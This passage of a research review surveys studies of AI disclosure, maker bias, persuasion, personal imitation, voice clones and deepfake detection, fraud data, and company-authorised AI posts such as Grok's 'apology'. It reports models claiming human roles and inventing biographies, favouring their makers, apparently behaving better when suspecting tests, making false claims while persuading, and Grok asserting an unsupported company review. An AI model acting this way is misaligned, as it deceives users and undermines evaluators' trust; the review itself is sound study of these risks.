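The average over the four human jobs was 36.2 per cent. Models disclosed more in response to later questions, perhaps because the last one asks about the model's "cognition", a word that invites an answer about machines. Someone who asks only where the surgeon trained will usually get a biography. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The operator's instructions specified only the job and the 25 years of experience, and the model made up the rest. An operator who only wanted expert-sounding answers may never have considered that the model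 would invent a biography.

Diep used only one wording for each job, and the surgeon's instructions describe a grander career than the adviser's, so the profession itself may not explain the gap between the two. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it disclosed that it was an AI. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), did so in 4.0 per cent of answers in human jobs, while a Google model with 4 billion did so in 34.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, at 74.2 per cent.

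Diep never asks outright whether the speaker is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) treats such direct questions as a separate category because the model does not have to infer what the user wants to know. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from AISI, tested 17 text models and 6 speech models with direct questions. It gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and used questions that people had typed or recorded in five languages.

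Text models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 per cent of cases, and speech models in 10 to 57 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 92 per cent. The rate was 86 per cent for GPT-5.1, 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. The benchmark also counts evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a model with a low rate did not necessarily claim to be human in most cases.

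The wording of the question explained 26 per cent of the variation in text and 37 per cent in speech, while the choice of model explained 18 and 10 per cent. A ranking of models based on a few questions could therefore change if different questions were used. Models also disclosed less in scenarios of deception, such as scams, than in customer service, although the instructions never mentioned disclosure. Disclosure rates were therefore lower where a false belief would do the user more harm. Only 31 per cent of the people who supplied questions asked directly. Others asked for a video call, or whether the speaker was married.

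An operator can change whether a model discloses that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. For the best models in *RealityTest*, the disclosure rate was 75 to 91 per cent with no role and 52 to 78 per cent with one. Adding "Never say you are AI" cut it to between 3 and 27 per cent. Diep tried to raise the rate in a second experiment, with 12,800 answers from models playing neurosurgeons. They disclosed in 22.7 per cent of answers without any addition, and "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6 per cent. The more general "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2 per cent, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a surgeon lowered it to 12.4 per cent. The effect of the "true nature" sentence varied widely between models, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

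### Favouring oneself and one's maker

Agents write a lot about their own merits and the companies behind them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models are more favourable to their own makers. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 kinds of question. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered the main hypotheses and methods before running the experiment, so they could not pick a convenient test afterwards.

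A raw comparison would mislead, because some stories are less damaging and some models are kinder to everyone. The statistical model therefore separates these effects:

*Y* = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

*Y* is the favourability of an answer and μ is the overall average. The next four terms correct for the model, the story, the judge and the question, and ε is the residual. χ is +½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ otherwise, so θ is the extra favour the maker receives. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on stories about its maker and 0.50 on the rest, while rival models score 0.52 and 0.50 on the same stories. The rivals' difference of 0.02 is due to the stories themselves, and subtracting it from the model's difference of 0.10 gives a θ of about 0.08.

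| Maker | Extra favour (θ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The judges scored on a scale from 1 to 5, so xAI's 0.148 is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's 0.036 is about 0.14. OpenAI's bias would not be noticeable in a single answer. In one of the most extreme answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question. It advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency.

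A model that excused every AI company equally would score zero, so this measure can't detect a bias towards AI in general. *Value Leakage* (2026) also compared answers about a model's own company with answers about others, using one question about whether an AI bubble would burst and another about a tweet on artificial general intelligence. Claude models favoured Anthropic on both, which agrees with Finke and Casper. GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google. With only two questions, this comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the one the larger study found for OpenAI.

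Finke and Casper do not know what causes the bias. A company might train it in on purpose or by accident, for instance through training text written by its own employees. A model might also come to protect its maker without anyone planning it. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics and also to be careful about harm to Anthropic's reputation. The passage on reputation concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, so it is at most weak evidence of intent.

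A model's idea of who it is also strongly affects what it writes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model sees a list of good and bad words and writes one of two names beside each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude 90 per cent of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which supplies no introductory instructions, it did so 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Adding one line telling the model it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91 per cent, and a line telling it that it was Claude lowered it to 0.4 per cent.

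Pairing words is very different from writing a public message, but weaker effects also appeared in more realistic tasks. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and an otherwise similar candidate who praised Gemini at 4.98. Across all tests of this kind, answers favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this is not mere role-play, because instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. Diep's findings weaken that argument, since the models in that study barely responded to a general call for honesty but responded strongly to a sentence about the specific point. The preference also extended to "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented, and to its fictitious maker. An operator who names an agent and describes its character may therefore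 be giving it an identity to boast about, though nobody has tested this on agents that post in public.

### What a line in a file changes

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested personality files on Moltbook itself. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five agents differed only in their personality files. One had the default file, and the other four had characters that the researchers wrote. None could edit its own file.

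"Oracle", whose file told it to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per message. "Explainer" averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. "Contrarian" used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default. The count includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however", so it measures argumentative style more than actual disagreement.

Changing the underlying model had a smaller effect on length, with averages between 92 and 216 words. But the comparison was biased towards finding a larger effect from the personality files, because the scheduled prompt reminded those agents to follow their personality each time they woke, while the agents in the model comparison were only told to engage with the site. Each condition also had just one agent, so it is unknown how much two agents with the same file would differ.

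These results make it plausible that MJ Rathbun's personality file, which included an instruction not to stand down, shaped the tone of the agent's attack. They don't show that the file caused the agent to attack. Testing that would require running many agents, some with the instruction and some without, and rejecting the same code from each.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of wording a warning. When they followed each tool result with a note naming the hazard and its consequences, harm fell in all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard left harm at between 83 and 98 per cent, and repeating a rule also left most of the harm in place. The bicycle shop's rule against recordings might likewise have worked better as a reminder, just before posting, that customers were about to see the owner's face making a false promise. However,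 somebody has to foresee a hazard before a note can name it.

Requiring confirmation worked even better, and the five models caused no harm. However, the confirmations came from a simulated user, which approved only what was part of the task. A real user, such as a shop owner who gets forty requests a day, may approve some without reading them.

### Suspected tests and missing filters

Some agents said they might be in a test. Doug told the false owner, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." Mira listed a test by the laboratory among the possible explanations. This suspicion makes a refusal harder to interpret, although it is also a sensible response to a real fraudster.

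A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. In at least 23 of Finke and Casper's samples, two Claude models showed signs of suspecting a test when a story was newer than their training data. Dismissing bad news about Anthropic as a possible fabrication increases the measured bias. But among the four companies whose models showed bias, each company's newest model showed the least, which could mean that the companies have improved their models or that newer models recognise tests and behave better in them.

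Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, while most people use a finished product with hidden instructions and filters. GPT-4o favoured itself in the product but not through the interface, because the interface lacked one of these instructions. Filters that are active during a test can also distort its results. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the simulations. They excluded these and found harm in 12 per cent of the remaining runs with the hazard. Counting the empty replies as good behaviour would have attributed the filter's effect to the model. AISI's hacking trial avoided this problem by running without such filters.

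The company that hosts a model can also interfere with legitimate messages. When a researcher asked the agent Quinn about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Moonshot's service cut off the answer with an "unknown error" message. Anyone who saw only the result could have mistaken the company's block for a refusal by the agent.

The operator's instructions matter at least as much. The 16 models Diep tested almost always acknowledged being AI when they had no assigned role, so a company that tested them only that way would have found nothing wrong.

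## Experiments on whether the public is deceived or persuaded

One of the models Diep tested falsely claimed to have attended a medical school, but no member of the public read the answer, so nobody knows whether it would have deceived anyone. Experiments on audiences measure whether a message deceives or persuades people by comparing those who received it with similar people who did not. Shambaugh had no such comparison when he estimated how many commenters sided with MJ Rathbun.

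### Measuring a shift of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. Participants then rated the statement again. A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation.

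The effect is the average final rating in the first group minus the average final rating in the control group. Suppose both groups start at 50. After the conversations, the first group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. It is not 11, because the control group rose by 2 points without anyone persuading it. An effect of 9 points doesn't mean that 9 per cent of people changed sides, because everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a long way.

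The average effect in the study was 9.4 points. About a month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### What made the models more persuasive

Some participants read a 200-word text by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation's effect was 2.94 points (41 per cent) larger than the text's, which implies that the text alone moved people by about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 imply nearly the same. MJ Rathbun's blog posts and the bicycle shop's announcements are one-way messages, so 7 points is a better guide to their likely effect than the figures for conversations. It is still a generous estimate, because these readers were taking part in a paid study.

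The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than this simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points, although tailored messages are often what people fear most about AI propaganda.

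Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points, so the training a developer does later can matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues tried such training on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an open model small enough for anyone to run on their own computer. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a separate model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, and that model chose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

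Models made less accurate claims when they were more persuasive. A language model with web search rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and the researchers checked its scores against those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were rated accurate when the instructions asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A model seems to run out of true claims when it has to produce more than 25 checkable ones in a single conversation.

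The false claims were probably a by-product, since they did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate lying, but less so about an operator who only asks an agent to be convincing and gets falsehoods nobody requested.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

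*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. This time the control group also chatted with an AI, about something unrelated to politics, so any effect of merely talking to a chatbot cancels out. Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a four-round tournament. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and did about eight hours of paid research. Top performers could win £1,000.

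| Persuader | Shift against the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public, chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

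Limiting the AI reduced its lead much more than helping the humans did. Debaters had written 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because the limit cut words, speed and claims together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but it shows that the lead depended on volume. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so speech imposes a similar limit. A voice agent might therefore have a smaller advantage, though this study tested only text.

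Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI 21.3 pence more. This makes the begging emails from Yun and Kudzu seem less absurd as a method. But participants had only just received the money, and it went to a well-known charity. The experiment did not test whether an agent could persuade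 strangers to pay for its own computing, which is a harder case to make.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, including petition signing, and found sizeable effects. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' account of it, effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and conversations containing a lot of information were less effective at getting people to act. The 13 points in the table are therefore a weak guide to what people will do.

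Some comparisons between AI and humans vary more than who is speaking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 12,988 participants, compared text conversations with chatbots to campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Any difference in their effects could come from the length or format as easily as from the AI. Samples are also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly covered public policy and used participants in the UK and the US, and extends its own tests to finance, health and participants in India.

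Experiments have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated is enough to make it less persuasive. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave some protection, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports some protection when people were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them.

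### An AI arguing about itself

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can persuade people that it is safe, that it has feelings, or that its maker deserves trust. This is a large gap because agents publish so much about themselves.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned how chatbots should behave, such as how human-like they should be. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone. A control group talked to the chatbots about travel, in case simply using a chatbot changed what people thought of chatbots.

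Individual answers on the chatbot proposals changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 on American political issues. These figures overstate the chatbots' influence because they count changes in either direction and include the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. People may also hold less firm opinions about chatbot design than about taxes.

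Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue and question experts. Opinions generally moved in similar directions. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots were mainly arguing in their own interest, though it doesn't rule it out. The correlation shows that proposals which gained support in one setting tended to gain it in the other, but the chatbots could still have pushed opinion modestly in their own favour.

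Two other kinds of study cover parts of the question. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read a description of a hypothetical assistant called Corion, but saw no messages from it, and rated how much of a mind it had. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), researchers told participants that a new model came from either an American or a Chinese company. The stated origin made no difference to how well the model persuaded them, but the messages were about social issues, not the company.

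Finke and Casper believe that the bias they found in four companies' models is large enough to have a substantial effect in real use, but they studied only the models' answers, not how people responded to them. *Value Leakage* also measured only what models wrote. A direct test could show one group a model's answer about its own maker and another group a rival model's answer to the same question, then ask both how much they trust that company.

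### Imitating one particular man

It is no longer difficult for an AI system to pass for a human in short text chats. In an experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a character. Imitating a specific person whom the judges know is harder.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players, one of whom the judge knows and the other of whom is imitating that person. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, which stops the judge from asking about a private memory. In a first round of tests without AI, where all the players in each group knew one another well, judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 games, little better than guessing.

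The imitation was of Wellyanto himself, and the researchers assembled it from four sources:

- an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received over about ten years
- his results on a standard personality test of 120 questions
- a description of his writing habits
- a 2,400-word autobiography, which took him an hour to write

Each time a message arrived, the program searched the archive for the 50 most similar passages and sent them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the other material and the chat so far. After a pause, the reply appeared at human typing speed. The researchers did no training, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

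Twenty of Wellyanto's friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, acted as judges. Nobody told them beforehand that an AI was playing. In ten games, the AI took Wellyanto's place and a friend tried to imitate him. Judges chose the AI as the real man in seven of these. In twenty other games, the AI played against Wellyanto himself, and judges chose the AI in seven.

| The AI's opponent | Judges chose the AI | 95% interval |
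|---|---|---|
| A friend imitating him | 7 of 10 games | 40 to 89% |
| The man himself | 7 of 20 games | 18 to 57% |

Neither result differs reliably from the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so the games don't show that the AI can fool a person's friends or that friends can spot it. If judges identify the man 65 per cent of the time, a study would need about 85 games to have a good chance of showing it. Wellyanto was also at a disadvantage in the second set of games because he was playing two at once.

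When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. Judges who noticed something odd mostly described exaggeration. The AI overused the emojis of the man it was impersonating and wrote "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, when he tends to save it for the end. It also didn't push back when a judge called it incompetent.

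Two facts suggest that imitation would work better outside the laboratory. The judges were friends who knew that one player was an impostor, whereas people who receive an ordinary email are seldom looking for one. The model was also old and has since been withdrawn. On the other hand, the person being imitated cooperated fully. A stranger attempting the same imitation would not have the autobiography or the personality test, and usually would not have the messages.

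That last obstacle is getting smaller. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released an add-on that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. An agent with that access has much of the data used for the imitation, and its operator may have granted the access only to find an old address. Wellyanto's archive also contained messages to or from 2,949 other people, none of whom had agreed to let an AI use them.

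### Cloned voices

A listener can mistake a cloned voice for that of the person it copies, or for a recording of a human. Experiments usually test one mistake or the other.

To test whether the public is deceived, Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings, averaging about 12 seconds each, and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and a commercial speech tool made the clones. The listeners gave 124,876 judgements in total. Most concerned blends of two voices, which leaves about 43,000 for the comparisons below.

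| Second recording | Listeners who heard the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same speaker on another occasion | 69% |
| An AI clone of the speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker of similar accent, age and sex | 26% |
| An AI clone of that different speaker | 27% |

Listeners recognised a genuine second recording only 69 per cent of the time, so the clones' 59 per cent should not be measured against 100. They also judged two similar strangers to be the same person about a quarter of the time. A real recording therefore raised the rate of "same person" judgements by 43 points over a similar stranger's recording, and a clone raised it by 32 points over a stranger's clone. By this measure, the clones preserved about three quarters of what makes a voice recognisable.

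In most trials the listener could not name the speaker, even though the speakers were famous. The result therefore applies more to a customer who has heard a shop's owner once or twice than to the owner's family. Of the 1,290 listeners, the ten most active made 30 per cent of the judgements, so the sample is less broad than its size suggests.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, by Barrington and colleagues in 2025, that used voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners took a clone for the real speaker in about 80 per cent of trials, but correctly said whether a recording was AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. Tang and Groh's lower figure of 59 per cent for the first measure came from different speech tools and recordings, so the difference does not show that clones have become worse.

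Results on how well people detect AI-generated voices vary widely. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online test in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of the fakes. Playing them examples first helped only slightly. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that many studies report accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent. In one study with a much lower result, participants who knew a professor recognised a clone of his or her voice as fake only 37 per cent of the time, which suggests that knowing someone's voice is not much protection.

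*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked participants to classify recordings of scam calls as AI or human. They classified an average of 6 out of 16 clips correctly, or 37.5 per cent, and the researchers calculated that they had almost no ability to tell the two apart. Someone who can't hear any difference should still get about half right if half the clips are AI. The lower score may partly reflect the mix of clips and the listeners' tendency to answer "human".

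### Generated video

*Synthetic Realities* (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and asked which were AI-generated. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had made the clip.

| Kind of clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI, animated from a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI, a real picture extended beyond its edges | 49% |
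| AI, made from a written description | 43% |

Participants most often mistook AI clips for real ones when the clips were made from a written description. These are also the easiest clips for an agent to produce, since it needs only a sentence. Participants also mistook 36 per cent of the real clips for AI. They had the most trouble judging nature footage.

The clips showed historical scenes, film material and landscapes. These are not much like the shop's video, which uses a face and voice the customers know to make a specific promise. Viewers might be better at spotting a fake when the face is familiar, or they might pay attention to the promise and not examine the face at all. The participants also knew that some of the clips were fake, whereas customers opening a message from their bicycle shop have no such warning.

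### When fakes are rare

In nearly all these tests, about half the items, or at least a large share, are fake. The same skill at spotting fakes gives much worse results where fakes are rare.

Take a detector, human or automatic, that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine items. Suppose 1 item in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 items:

1. 100 are fake, and the detector flags 90 of them.
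2. 9,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 990 of them.
3. It has flagged 1,080 items, of which 90 are fake. That is 8.3 per cent.

In general, if *r* is the share of items that are fake, *d* the share of fakes detected and *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged items that are fake = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If there were equal numbers of fake and genuine items, the same detector would be right about 90 per cent of what it flags. The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the first there are so many genuine items that its occasional mistakes about them outnumber the fakes.

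Human viewers are far less accurate than this imaginary detector. Assuming the three AI methods in *Synthetic Realities* supplied equal numbers of clips, participants caught 57 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 36 per cent of the real footage. If 1 clip in 100 were fake, only about 1.6 per cent of the clips they flagged would be fake. Customers who distrusted any odd-looking video from the shop would mostly reject real ones.

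The calculation also shows why one accuracy figure can't apply to every setting. A reader who suspects a post on a site like Moltbook, where most posts come from machines, will usually be right, but the same suspicion about a family's voicemail will usually be wrong, because nearly every message there is genuine. This is a reason to check messages by some other means, such as ringing back on a known number, rather than to train people to listen harder.

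### Impersonation fraud

Official fraud figures cover real scams outside the laboratory, but only those that victims noticed and reported. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), people filed more than a million reports about imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20 per cent more than the year before. Imposter scams made up about a third of the 3 million fraud reports the FTC received and just over a fifth of the $15.9 billion in total reported losses.

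The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 32,424 complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre about criminals posing as government officials, with losses of $798 million. The two agencies' totals may overlap. GovExec (2026) reports about 17,300 such complaints and $405 million in losses for 2024, and describes a wider surge in impersonation fraud fuelled by AI voices and messages.

The FBI's figures give little evidence that AI is the main cause of that rise. Of the 32,424 complaints, 260 (0.8 per cent) mentioned AI. Victims often can't tell when AI was used, so the true share is probably higher, but even five times as many would be only 4 per cent. The FTC attributes part of the increase in government impersonation in its own figures to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls, which anyone can write without AI.

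Across all types of crime, 22,364 complaints to the FBI mentioned AI. They reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, a small amount given how many warnings describe them.

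People ran nearly all of this fraud. The FBI describes AI as a tool that criminals use to write messages, clone voices and build false profiles. It attributes most of the cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion, to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Neither agency publishes a count of fraud that an AI agent began on its own, but their figures show how much money a successful false identity can bring in, whether a person or an AI is behind it.

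### Scarce attention and cheap messages

The usual objection to the persuasion experiments is that hardly anyone outside a study would sit through such a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 work, paid survey participants chatted for a median of 14 minutes about a policy they usually hadn't chosen. The researchers accept this point but add that, in digital media, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

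The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Although much smaller, the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is still remarkable for a single conversation months earlier.

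An agent can send a great many messages for almost no money. A fundraising conversation in the 2026 study typically took five turns and ten minutes. The canvassers received £140 an hour, so a typical conversation cost about £23 in wages. Five replies from a model would cost about 20 cents at the 3.9 cents per call that Wellyanto and colleagues paid.

A conversation takes the other person's time, which the agent cannot reduce. Suppose an agent writes to a million people and one in a thousand stops to talk. If those thousand move by 13 points, the average shift across the million is 0.013 points. Writing to ten million would produce ten times as many conversations but leave the average unchanged. Websites and messaging services can also block accounts that send messages in bulk. The Iranian campaign's little-noticed social media comments fit this pattern better than they fit the laboratory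 results.

The reply is much stronger for fraud, because a swindler can profit without changing the average person's mind. The average loss in complaints about AI-related investment scams was about $145,000, enough to pay for more than 700,000 conversations at 20 cents each. The FBI reports that scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target.

It is also easier to get the attention of people whose work requires them to read what strangers send. The maintainers whom Mythos 5 targeted in the British test had to look at its pull request, and a newsroom has to open its email. A single message can reach them, so the low response rates of mass campaigns offer them little protection.

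Hundreds of millions of people also start conversations with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. An agent posting on a public site has to compete for attention, but a user who asks a chatbot about its maker is already paying attention. If a slanted answer changes what such users believe, repeated use could matter more than how quickly the effect of any single conversation fades, but the follow-up study did not test repeated conversations over months.

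## What companies let their AI systems say in public

Someone who asks a chatbot about its maker can easily mistake the answer for the company's own view. Companies sometimes read and approve a model's words before release and sometimes only give the model an account to post from, but the text looks much the same either way.

### A retired model's essays

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026. Staff first asked the model about its retirement and its preferences, in what Anthropic calls retirement interviews. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced the result, a newsletter called Claude's Corner, for which the model would write a weekly essay for at least three months.

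Anthropic reviews each essay Opus 3 writes and posts it by hand. It does not edit the essays and promises "a high bar for vetoing any content". It says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company and that the company does not necessarily endorse what the model writes.

The essays in Claude's Corner are authorised publications in the model's own name. They resemble columns on a newspaper's opinion page, where an editor approves a column for print without endorsing its opinions. But a columnist stands behind the column and can lose the job over it. Goffman calls the party who stands behind the words the principal, and these essays have an author but no principal, unless the model counts as one.

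Anthropic's choice of prompt also shapes an "unedited" essay. The company planned to try different prompts, from very minimal ones to ones containing earlier essays, news or company updates. In its announcement, it did not commit to publishing the prompts or reporting vetoes.

The announcement is also a little unclear about how the blog began. It calls the blog a response to Opus 3's "request for an ongoing channel", but later says that staff asked the model about its preferences and it expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic then suggested a blog, and the model agreed. A model that goes along with most suggestions would also have agreed. Anthropic concedes that the context, the model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers.

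The Decoder complained in its headline that Anthropic can't stop humanising its models. This criticism is fair when applied to the talk of requests, but less fair when applied to the arrangement, since readers at least learn who checked the text and what the company declines to endorse.

### Grok's "apology"

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers users from its own account on the social network X. On 28 December 2025, it posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A user later told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok replied with a note of deep regret that attributed the image to a failure in safeguards and included the words "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

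Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that most news sites covering the reply left out the prompt. It also reproduces Grok's response to a request for "a defiant non-apology", which said that the image was "just pixels" and that anybody who couldn't handle innovation could log off. Several users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

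News outlets reported only the contrite version. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists headlines with "Grok says" at Reuters and "Grok Apologizes" at Newsweek, along with a CNBC report that Grok had said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Reuters later changed its headline, and Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the post a formal apology and dated it 28 December, the day of the image, although the post embedded in the article is from 1 January.

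Grok's expression of regret probably misled fewer people than its statement that "xAI is reviewing", which is a factual claim about what the company's employees are doing. The user's request didn't include that information, so unless xAI had put it in Grok's instructions, the model had no source for it. xAI had authorised the account to answer strangers, and a stranger asked for this particular text, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone at xAI approved it.

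The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about 340 a minute, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period. Techdirt reports that after the apology, but before X announced any limits, Wired watched Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes. On 8 January X limited image requests to paying users. Later that month it announced that nobody could prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and said in its own name that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Readers who trusted the headlines would have believed that repairs were under way about a week before X visibly restricted anything.

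Techdirt concludes that a language model cannot admit to anything, which is a sound rule for reporters. xAI is still responsible for Grok's account, and a Hamburg court has held the company liable for a false claim that Grok posted. But that liability doesn't make a post by Grok evidence of what the company knew or planned.

### Who signs a proof

Authority is a more formal question for research papers, because journals have rules about who can be listed as an author. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

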